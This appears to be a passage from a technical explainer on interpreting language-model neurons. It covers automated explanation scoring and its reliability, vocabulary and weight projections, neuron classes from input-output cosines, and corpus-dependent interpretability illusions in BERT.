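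*NeuronScope* writes a separate explanation for each meaning it finds in a neuron, rather than picking the best single explanation for the whole neuron. GPT-4o drafts broad explanations from the top examples and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering program groups similar conditions, and each group becomes one meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites each meaning's explanation up to five times, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

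For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, three drafts produced 16 conditions and then six final explanations. One explanation described the plus sign in records of code changes, and another described the # that begins a Python comment. Across four layers in each of three models, the rewriting raised average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, such as from 0.334 to 0.390 in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. Some gain is expected because the method picks the best of up to 40 candidates using the same kind of score. The study covered only the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often.

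The splitting itself is harder to assess. *NeuronScope* found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in the other two models, but these meanings can be related. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, the three explanations were the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns in general. Rolla is a town in Missouri, so these look more like one meaning described at three levels of detail than three separate ones. Each explanation also targets the excerpts for its own meaning, so a good score for one meaning doesn't show how well the whole set predicts the neuron.

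### Auditing the highest scores

Huang and colleagues tested whether explanations with very high scores are accurate. They took 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 and treated each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron activates on everything it describes and on nothing else. Such a claim can fail in two ways:

- In a Type I error, the explanation fits the text but the neuron doesn't activate. The neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to activate on "Thursday" in a sentence that began with that word.
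- In a Type II error, the neuron activates on text that the explanation doesn't cover. The same neuron activated on "Philadelphia".

To look for Type I errors, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the text that fit their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons (recall).

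The errors often pointed to a better explanation. The "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and tended not to activate on days that didn't follow "on". It seems to respond to certain nouns after "on", and days of the week are a common case. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", activated about as strongly on words for big changes as on words for small ones.

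The audit was strict partly because it counted any activation above zero. A faint activation on an unrelated word hurts an explanation as much as a strong one, though it would barely change a correlation score. Vague wording also makes explanations hard to score. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain "related to", and it isn't obvious whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

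The gap between the scores and the audit is mostly what one would expect from top-and-random scoring. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that five random excerpts include it is about 0.5%, and the top excerpts won't include it unless it appears near "2000". The explanation can therefore get a perfect score almost every time. Testing the neuron on text chosen to include "2001" would reveal the error.

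Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced certain neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, places and other common concepts.

In most of these tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer no more often than randomly chosen neurons. The exception was numbers, where the effect was somewhat larger. Neurons chosen because their activations matched the concept in the test prompts had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. The layer therefore carries the information, but the written explanations did poorly at identifying which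 neurons carry it.

The researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer. This is a demanding standard, since a neuron that shares a concept with hundreds of others can contribute to the answer without being able to change it alone.

### Models with random weights

A high score does not by itself show that a unit does something the model has learned, because units from a model with random weights can score similarly. Heap and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of various sizes with SAEs trained on copies whose weights had been replaced by random numbers with the same average and spread. They scored 100 features from each SAE with fuzzing. The scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped at the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, but the trained models scored higher at smaller sizes.

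These scores may be correct. A network with random weights still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can find features that respond to a single token. For such a feature, the explanation "the word stop" may be accurate. When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving every occurrence of a token a different random embedding, the scores fell to around chance. In the trained models, but not the randomised ones, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, a difference that fuzzing scores don't reflect.

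The experiment used SAE features, and SAEs are trained to find sparse patterns, so neurons with random weights might score lower. But for neurons too, an explanation can predict activations accurately even if the neuron does nothing useful for the model.

### Scores without an explanation

Chen looked for ways to score well without reading the explanation. One data source was Neuronpedia, a website that hosts explanations and stores the results of fuzzing tests. These tests mark the strongly activating tokens in passages that activate a feature, 1.9 on average, and randomly chosen tokens in passages that don't, 3.6 on average. For a given feature, every inactive passage has the same number of marks. A rule that is given this number and only counts marks was right 96.9% of the time across 500 features from GPT-2 small, compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the explanations.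 (Both figures give equal weight to active and inactive passages.) A version of the rule that uses only the marks, without being given the number, reached 90.5%.

The OpenAI data for GPT-2 XL neurons have a similar weakness. The files list the five top excerpts before the random ones. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for every other token. This gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this shortcut. The comparison shows how high a top-and-random score someone can get by telling the top excerpts from the random ones, without knowing which tokens activate the neuron.

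This doesn't show that the scorers ignore explanations. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B barely changed, so that model had probably not been counting marks. Chen also ran the simulation for the 400 neurons with Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. It scored 0.197 with the correct explanations and 0.017 after Chen shuffled them among the neurons. Explanations clearly carry information, but a score of 0.2 or 0.8 is hard to interpret without the score of a rule that doesn't use them on the same data, and Chen recommends reporting both.

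### How much scores vary between runs

The score of a single unit can also depend heavily on chance. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same SAE features repeatedly, changing the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanation, or the wording of the explanation. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

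reliability = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If features differ from each other with a variance of 0.01, and repeated scores for the same feature vary with a variance of 0.04, the reliability is 0.2. Values below 0.5 count as poor. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the results were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
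|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A feature's simulation score on one draw of examples did not predict its score on a new draw from the same corpus. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing was the only test whose scores also changed substantially when an explanation was reworded without changing its meaning.

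The corpus figures are harder to interpret, because a feature may actually behave differently on Wikipedia than on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two collections of general web text, where such a difference is less likely to be the cause.

Researchers often use such scores to compare types of SAE. Together, the four choices above accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE, on every test and in both models studied. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages over many features varied less, with mean detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. Nobody has published the same analysis for neurons, but neurons are scored by the same procedures. A score of 0.6 instead of 0.5 in a single run is therefore not a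 good reason to choose one neuron over another.

### Why scores don't cover what a neuron writes

All of these tests except ablation scoring use only the neuron's activations, so even a perfectly reliable score from them would not measure the neuron's effect. If we reversed the sign of every output weight, a neuron that had made a year more likely would make it less likely, but its activations on the same text would not change. Its top examples, explanation, and simulation, detection and fuzzing scores would also stay the same.

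Ablation scoring uses the output only to measure how much the errors in the predicted activations matter. The toy neuron from the first section activates on evidence for a year and then lowers the "year" logit. If a simulator predicted its activations perfectly from the word "years", the neuron would get an ablation score of 1, and it would get the same score if it raised the logit instead.

OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it released the explanations, using the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might help the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

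Paulo and colleagues proposed a separate test called intervention scoring. They amplify a feature while the model generates text, and an explainer model describes what the change makes more likely. A scoring model then measures how much better that description fits text generated with the amplification than without it. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. One of them made the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple pattern.

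EleutherAI describes a similar feature in a Pythia model. It activates on various function words and punctuation marks, and Llama 3 70B found no pattern among them. The researchers then showed Llama the tokens that the feature promotes, according to a vocabulary projection. These included "her", "she" and "herself", and Llama's revised explanation mentioned female pronouns.

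## What can be read from a neuron's weights without running the model?

A neuron's weights include the vector it adds to the residual stream, which a record of its activations leaves out. The weights are the same for every text, so reading them takes no corpus and very little computing power. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of all the neurons in each model in less than a minute, but took about 25 hours to collect top-activating examples for OLMo-7B from 20 million tokens.

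A neuron's weight vector is hard to interpret on its own because it is a list of unlabelled numbers, 4,096 of them in OLMo-7B. Researchers therefore compare it with another vector whose role they know, which can be a token's row in the unembedding matrix, the input weights of another component, or another weight vector of the same neuron.

### Curve detectors in image models

Research on image models came first. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares a network's weights to a compiled program. Someone reverse-engineering the program has to work out what each variable holds before the instructions make sense. Similarly, a large weight between two neurons means little to a reader who doesn't know what either neuron responds to.

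The classic case is a family of ten curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each responds to curves at a particular orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four based on how the neurons respond to images and three based on the weights.

The image analysis in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) focused on one neuron, 3b:379. The researchers sampled images from across its activation range, and Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. Clear curves at the right orientation activated the neuron most strongly, and flatter or slightly rotated curves activated it less. Simple drawings of curves also activated it, up to 24 standard deviations above its average, which suggests that it wasn't just a clock detector, even though many of the top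 images were clocks.

The weights supported the same conclusion. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, each connected to each full detector by a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve. The full detector therefore activates when simpler detectors respond to short pieces of curve all along that shape. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve, so they inhibit the full detector.

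In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. The network's neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations roughly as the original neurons did. This is a demanding test, because a vague or mistaken account of the weights would not have produced a working copy.

Curve detectors are a favourable case, though. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and they describe another InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. Even some curve detectors don't show up in any single neuron; *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found them using sparse autoencoders.

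### Vocabulary projection of the output weights

Language models are easier in one respect, because a vocabulary projection compares a neuron's output weights with the vectors of known tokens. With W_U for the unembedding matrix, the formula is:

logit effects = W_U w_out

The result is one number per token, the change in its logit when the neuron's activation is 1.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) applies this to whole MLP layers. It treats a layer's output as an update to a distribution over the vocabulary and splits that update into contributions from single neurons. Many of these promoted tokens that people could recognise as a concept. Using these findings to control GPT-2's predictions reduced the toxicity of its text by almost 50%, which suggests that at least some projections describe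 real effects.

The simplest way to read a projection is to look at the tokens with the highest and lowest values. This has a weakness in common with top-activating examples, since any vector, even a random one, has a highest-scoring token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at the shape of the whole distribution, using its variance and two other statistics:

skew = average of ((z − μ) / s)³

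kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / s)⁴

Here z is the effect on one token, μ is the average effect over the vocabulary, and s is the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign, so the skew is positive when the outliers are mostly above the average and negative when they are mostly below it. The fourth power removes the sign and magnifies large deviations, so the kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie very far from the rest. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

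Four neurons in a model with only ten tokens show how these numbers behave:

| Neuron | Effects on the ten tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on one token, 0 on nine | 0.09 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Suppression | −1 on one token, 0 on nine | 0.09 | −2.7 | 8.1 |
| Partition | +1 on five tokens, −1 on five | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No clear pattern | −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.012 | 0 | 2.5 |

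In the first row, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The promoted token is therefore 3 standard deviations above the average, and the other nine are a third of a standard deviation below it. The kurtosis is (3⁴ + 9 × (1/3)⁴) / 10, or about 8.1, and nearly all of it comes from the one promoted token.

Larger vocabularies allow much higher kurtosis. If a neuron raised the logits of 351 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equally and left the others unchanged, its kurtosis would be about 141. Real neurons also shift the other logits a little, which lowers the kurtosis.

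The names in the table come from Gurnee and colleagues, who found clear examples of each type in GPT-2 medium. One prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, and another neuron suppresses the same set. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket. One partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't, so it affects nearly the whole vocabulary and helps determine whether a new word starts.

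The types also occur in different parts of the model. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through GPT-2 medium until close to the end, where there is a sudden shift to suppression neurons. All five copies of the model, trained from different random starting weights, had this pattern. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could in principle have produced the pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

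The number of neurons in these types depends on the cutoffs chosen. Gerstner and Schütze set a very strict kurtosis threshold for OLMo-7B and fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000. This gave 1,729 prediction and suppression neurons, mostly in the final layers, out of the model's 352,256 neurons.

In a model with gated neurons, such as OLMo, the output weights alone don't show whether a neuron predicts or suppresses a token, because the activation can be negative. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the activation's usual sign from the two input weight vectors, though they don't consider the guess very reliable. If the two vectors point in similar directions, both readings tend to be positive together, which makes the activation positive.

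High kurtosis may also indicate that a neuron has a single meaning. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested this on "concept vectors", the output weights of neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. This evidence is partly circular, because the concept vectors were first noticed for their clear vocabulary projections. But there is separate evidence that they matter, since removing them made the models worse at producing knowledge about those concepts.

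Kurtosis also rose sharply early in the training of OLMo 2 7B, mainly in the middle and final layers, so high kurtosis is learned. The same paper uses kurtosis as the basis for ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into several high-kurtosis directions.

A vocabulary projection assumes that the neuron affects the model's output directly. This assumption is safest in the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow, and least safe in the first, where the neuron's output can affect every later layer. The projection also treats the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling, although a neuron with large output weights can change the scale. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the unembedding matrix that shifts all logits equally before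 projecting.

### Projecting the input weights

The same multiplication works for the input weights, where it lists the tokens whose vectors would most increase the neuron's pre-activation. Researchers can use the embedding matrix, W_E, for neurons that respond to the current token, because it holds the vectors with which tokens enter the residual stream. They can use the unembedding matrix for neurons that respond to a prediction earlier layers have already written to the stream.

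The choice between W_U and W_E can change the reading. Using W_U, Gerstner and Schütze found that neuron 5772 in layer 4 of OLMo-7B promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian". Using W_E, they found that all three of its weight vectors pointed to "Egypt", which also activates the neuron. The two readings are compatible, since "ian" is likely to follow "Egypt". But the researchers picked such neurons unsystematically, often because they activated strongly on a particular name, so the example is weak evidence of how often the readings agree.

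Models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but Llama 3.1 8B has separate ones. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B for their main tests because the residual stream is most closely aligned with the unembedding matrix in middle-to-late layers. For Gemma 2 2B, they also included layer 4.

This reading assumes that the stream at the neuron's layer is made up largely of token vectors, but many neurons respond to other information. Gurnee and colleagues describe one that activates when the previous token contains a comma, and others that depend on how far into the text a token is. Attention and position embeddings add this information to the stream, and it doesn't necessarily lie along any token's vector. For these neurons, the top tokens in the projection could be accidental.

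The projection also leaves out the bias, so it ranks tokens without showing which would activate the neuron. A gated neuron has two lists, one for each set of input weights, and its activation depends on the product of the two scores. In models whose normalisation includes a learned scale for each dimension, researchers have to multiply the input weights by that scale before projecting them.

### Connections between components

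A neuron can also respond to what an earlier neuron has written. The strength of the connection from neuron A to a later neuron B is:

connection = w_out of A · w_in of B

If neuron A's output weights are (0.5, 1, 0) and neuron B's input weights are (2, −0.5, 1), the connection strength is their dot product, 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. Ignoring normalisation, an activation of 4 in A therefore raises B's input by 2. This describes A by its effect inside the model without running any tokens through it, but it is informative only if we already know what B does.

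Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of product to find neurons that switch off attention heads. An attention head, one of the units in a layer's attention part, compares a query vector computed from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. It divides a fixed total of attention among the positions according to how well their keys match the query. Heads often place nearly all of their attention on the marker at the start of the text. The marker's vector contains no information about the text and is usually small. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, it is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head that attends only to the marker therefore adds almost nothing to the stream.

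To find neurons that push a head into this state, the researchers calculated:

score = (W_Q w_out) · k_start

W_Q is the matrix that turns the stream into the head's query, and k_start is the key of the start marker. A positive score means activating the neuron should draw the head's attention to the marker and weaken the head's output. The highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 did have this effect. When the researchers removed the neuron's positive activations from that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. A vocabulary projection of this neuron would not have revealed the effect, because it doesn't pass directly to the logits.

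The number of connections is a practical problem. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, which makes about 4.6 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, so researchers generally look at the largest connections. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the many small weights matter, and some connections may be by-products of superposition.

Using a product of weights also means assuming that both neurons are active in the same texts and that nothing in between cancels the first one's output. Longer chains require a stronger assumption. To connect neurons through an intermediate layer, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights along the way and ignore the nonlinear functions between them, which can hide real connections. For example, some InceptionV1 neurons detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. The two cases cancel out in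 the multiplied weights, so neurons for fine texture two layers earlier appear to have no influence.

### Comparing a neuron's input and output weights

Neither projection shows how a neuron changes the thing it responds to. Gerstner and Schütze measure this with the cosine between the neuron's own weight vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they are opposite. If a plain neuron's input and output weights have a cosine near 1, the neuron strengthens the direction it detects, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If the cosine is near −1, the neuron weakens that direction, which they call depletion. The toy "year" neuron has a cosine of exactly −1, so it dampens the model's confidence in a year.

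A gated neuron has two input vectors, so its class depends on two cosines. The sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's output unchanged.

To see what each class does, suppose one dimension of the stream represents evidence that the next token is "review", and another represents evidence that it is a verb. In the idealised neurons below, every weight vector has length 1 and lies along a single dimension. The last three columns give the change that each neuron makes to the "review" dimension, using Swish:

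| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | "review" 2, verb 3 | "review" −2, verb 3 | "review" 2, verb −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | +5.7 | −5.7 | −0.3 |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | −5.7 | +5.7 | +0.3 |
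| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | +5.3 | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional enrichment neuron uses the verb dimension as its gate. It strengthens any evidence for or against "review" when a verb is likely, and does almost nothing when a verb is unlikely. The proportional change neuron instead uses "review" as its gate, and raises or lowers "review" depending on whether a verb is likely. The orthogonal output neuron writes to a third dimension, so it does not change "review".

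In practice, cosines can fall anywhere between -1 and 1, so the cutoff of 0.5 is a choice. Gerstner and Schütze call it relatively permissive, but it is far above chance. In the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo-7B, two random vectors almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

### Results on 12 models

Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in 12 models of about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, meaning they belong to one of the first five classes in the table. This share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons perform conditional enrichment.

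OLMo-7B has a larger share of such neurons, about 45%:

| Class | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

In all 12 models, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers. The median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive early on and negative by the end, so the last layers tend more towards depletion. The details vary by model. In Yi-6B, 68% of neurons in the first layer perform conditional enrichment, but almost none do in the next few layers, and the share rises again around the middle. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion reaches 17% of neurons in one middle layer.

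The pattern doesn't hold in older models with plain neurons. In GPT-2, neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights are mostly in the first quarter of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons that activate very frequently are of this kind, and said they couldn't explain this result.

They also noticed that the cosine in GPT-2 is rarely above 0.8 or below -0.8, and Gerstner and Schütze found that the cosines of gated neurons also stay clearly short of 1. Most enrichment neurons therefore don't simply amplify what is already in the stream. They may add something related, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle layers use such neurons to collect facts about the things a text mentions, and that the last layers use depletion to remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They had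 not yet tested either idea by ablation.

### Double checking

In most gated neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly orthogonal. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two vectors still often test for the same concept, rather than for two unrelated conditions like those in the "review" and verb example. They call this double checking.

This is possible because two orthogonal vectors can both be similar to a third. Take a stream with two dimensions:

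w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1), u = (1, 1)

The two input vectors have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with u. If u represents a token, both input vectors partly detect that token.

Having two different input vectors makes a neuron more selective. If both were (1, 0), the neuron would respond to any stream with a positive first dimension, which is half of the plane. At (1, −1), for example, its activation would be 0.73, the same as at u, even though (1, −1) is orthogonal to u. With w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1), the activation is still 0.73 at u but −0.73 at (1, −1). It is strongly positive only when both dimensions are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. When both are negative, Swish leaves a weak positive activation, such as 0.27 at (−1, −1). This selectivity may explain why conditional enrichment is so much more common than plain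 enrichment.

Neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B has two input vectors with a cosine of only −0.03, but both point towards tokens such as "here". The neuron promotes "there", and its strongest activation in the sample was on the words "here or". Its cosines place it in the orthogonal output class, even though "here" and "there" are related.

A neuron's class therefore describes geometry, and interpreting it in terms of meaning requires assuming that similar directions represent similar concepts. The cosines also don't show what the directions represent or how often the gate opens. To find out, Gerstner and Schütze used vocabulary projections and top-activating examples. They did this in detail for six neurons, all from the last few layers and chosen because they looked easy to interpret.

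## Why do the top examples change with the dataset?

Top-activating examples can only come from the corpus a researcher has chosen. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of changing only the corpus. BERT is an encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors instead of predicting the next token. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through one unmodified copy of BERT and looked at which sentences in each corpus activated a neuron most.

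Their main example is neuron 221 in the last layer:

| Corpus | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Events introduced by a full date |
| Random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | Not reported |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

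The researchers don't name the pattern in the novels, but all three sentences they print fit this description. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs" with some confidence.

The weights were identical throughout, so the difference in examples came from the corpus alone. People can also alter an image model's weights so that a neuron's top examples change on the same dataset, while the model's performance barely changes.

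### The annotation experiment

BERT places a special marker at the start of each text, and researchers often use the marker's final vector as a summary of the whole text. The vector has 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of them a neuron, so a neuron has one activation per sentence. They also tested random directions, which are vectors of 768 random numbers. A sentence's activation along a random direction is the dot product of the sentence's vector and the direction. In two dimensions, a sentence with the vector (3, 4) has an activation of 3 on the first neuron and 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4 along the direction (0.6, −0.8).

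The researchers collected the ten top-activating sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, and added 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set, counting any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
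|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

Each corpus covers some topics more than others, which explains why some random sets contained a pattern. But far too few did to explain the 80% for neurons.

The patterns also changed from corpus to corpus. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Two of the corpora come from Wikipedia, so even a neuron whose pattern depended entirely on the type of text might have fewer than four. Each corpus had only five to eight neuron sets. The patterns were least reliable in the novels, where both annotators found a pattern in only three of the six sets.

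### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: the corpora contain different kinds of sentences, BERT places similar sentences close together, and people see patterns that aren't there.

The four corpora formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map of the sentence vectors, and a simple linear classifier could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. A neuron measures only one of the 768 dimensions, so two sentences can have the same activation and still be far apart. For example, if a song question is at (3, 4) and a sentence about a business card is at (3, −4), both activate the first neuron at 3, but they are 8 units apart. If the Quora questions all lie near the first point and the novels near the second, the neuron's top examples will be a different kind of sentence in each corpus.

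Combining the corpora into one list may not help. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations for every neuron and every pair of corpora, and the two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other, so a combined top ten would come entirely from one corpus. A list drawn from chat conversations and web text, as in *NeuronScope*, could also leave out one source unless it reserves places for each. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

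The separation of the corpora explains why the patterns differ, but not why patterns appear at all. The researchers attribute the patterns to local coherence, meaning that sentences close together in BERT's vector space tend to have similar content. If the sentences at the far end of a direction come from one small neighbourhood, they will look alike even if the direction itself has no meaning.

To test this, they compared how similar the top ten sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours. The more the two distributions overlapped, the higher the score, up to a maximum of 1. Sets with a pattern scored 0.026 on average and sets without one scored 0.010, a statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that the patterns come primarily from local coherence. This seems too strong, because both scores are close to zero and the difference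 was significant in only two of the four corpora when tested separately.

A few unusual sentences also appear on many lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Many of these lists therefore reflect how unusual the sentences are as much as what a particular neuron responds to. Questions with nested quotation marks, including the song questions for neuron 221, topped the lists of several neurons. But outliers explain only part of the effect, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10% of the questions.

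The annotators also differed. One found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6 (a set can contain more than one). The six annotators didn't all judge the same sets, so some of this difference may come from the sentences.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

A direction in BERT's vector space could still have a consistent meaning that the top ten sentences fail to show. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the model might represent a concept:

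- A global concept becomes more common as one moves along a direction, whatever the starting point.
- A dataset-level concept does so only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept forms a cluster of similar sentences, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

The difference shows up when we sort a corpus by a neuron's activation and divide it into fifths. The made-up numbers below are the percentage of sentences about maths in each fifth, from the lowest activations to the highest:

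| Type of concept | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Dataset-level | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 |
| Local | 2, 6, 1, 0, 3 | 1, 0, 4, 1, 2 |

All three could produce the same top ten in corpus 1. If this corpus has 10,000 sentences, the highest fifth contains 2,000, and in the "local" row 60 of these are about maths. If those 60 cluster at the very top of the range, the top ten will all be about maths, even though the second-lowest fifth contains twice as many maths sentences.

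The researchers ran a version of this test on real data, using single tokens to stand in for concepts. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, they checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups. By chance, this would happen 1.7% of the time (in 2 of the 120 possible orders). In a single corpus, it happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs.

Only about 1.6% of the pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four corpora. This is far more than the roughly 0.06% expected if the trends were independent across corpora, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. But only about one in 17 of the trends in the Quora data also held in the other three corpora, so a researcher who looked only at Quora would usually be wrong to treat a trend as global.

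The tokens that most often had trends in all four corpora were the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was". This suggests that at least some of the global directions track grammar or style, which a reader looking for a shared topic could easily miss.

Even a direction with global meaning can have confusing top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a dataset where each sentence expresses only one of them. The top ten sentences might then include one for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

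### What the random directions imply

People found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a coherent list is not evidence that a neuron is special. Suppose someone is shown a list that could come from either a neuron or a random direction, and finds a pattern in it. By Bayes' rule:

odds that it is a neuron = previous odds × 0.80 / 0.82

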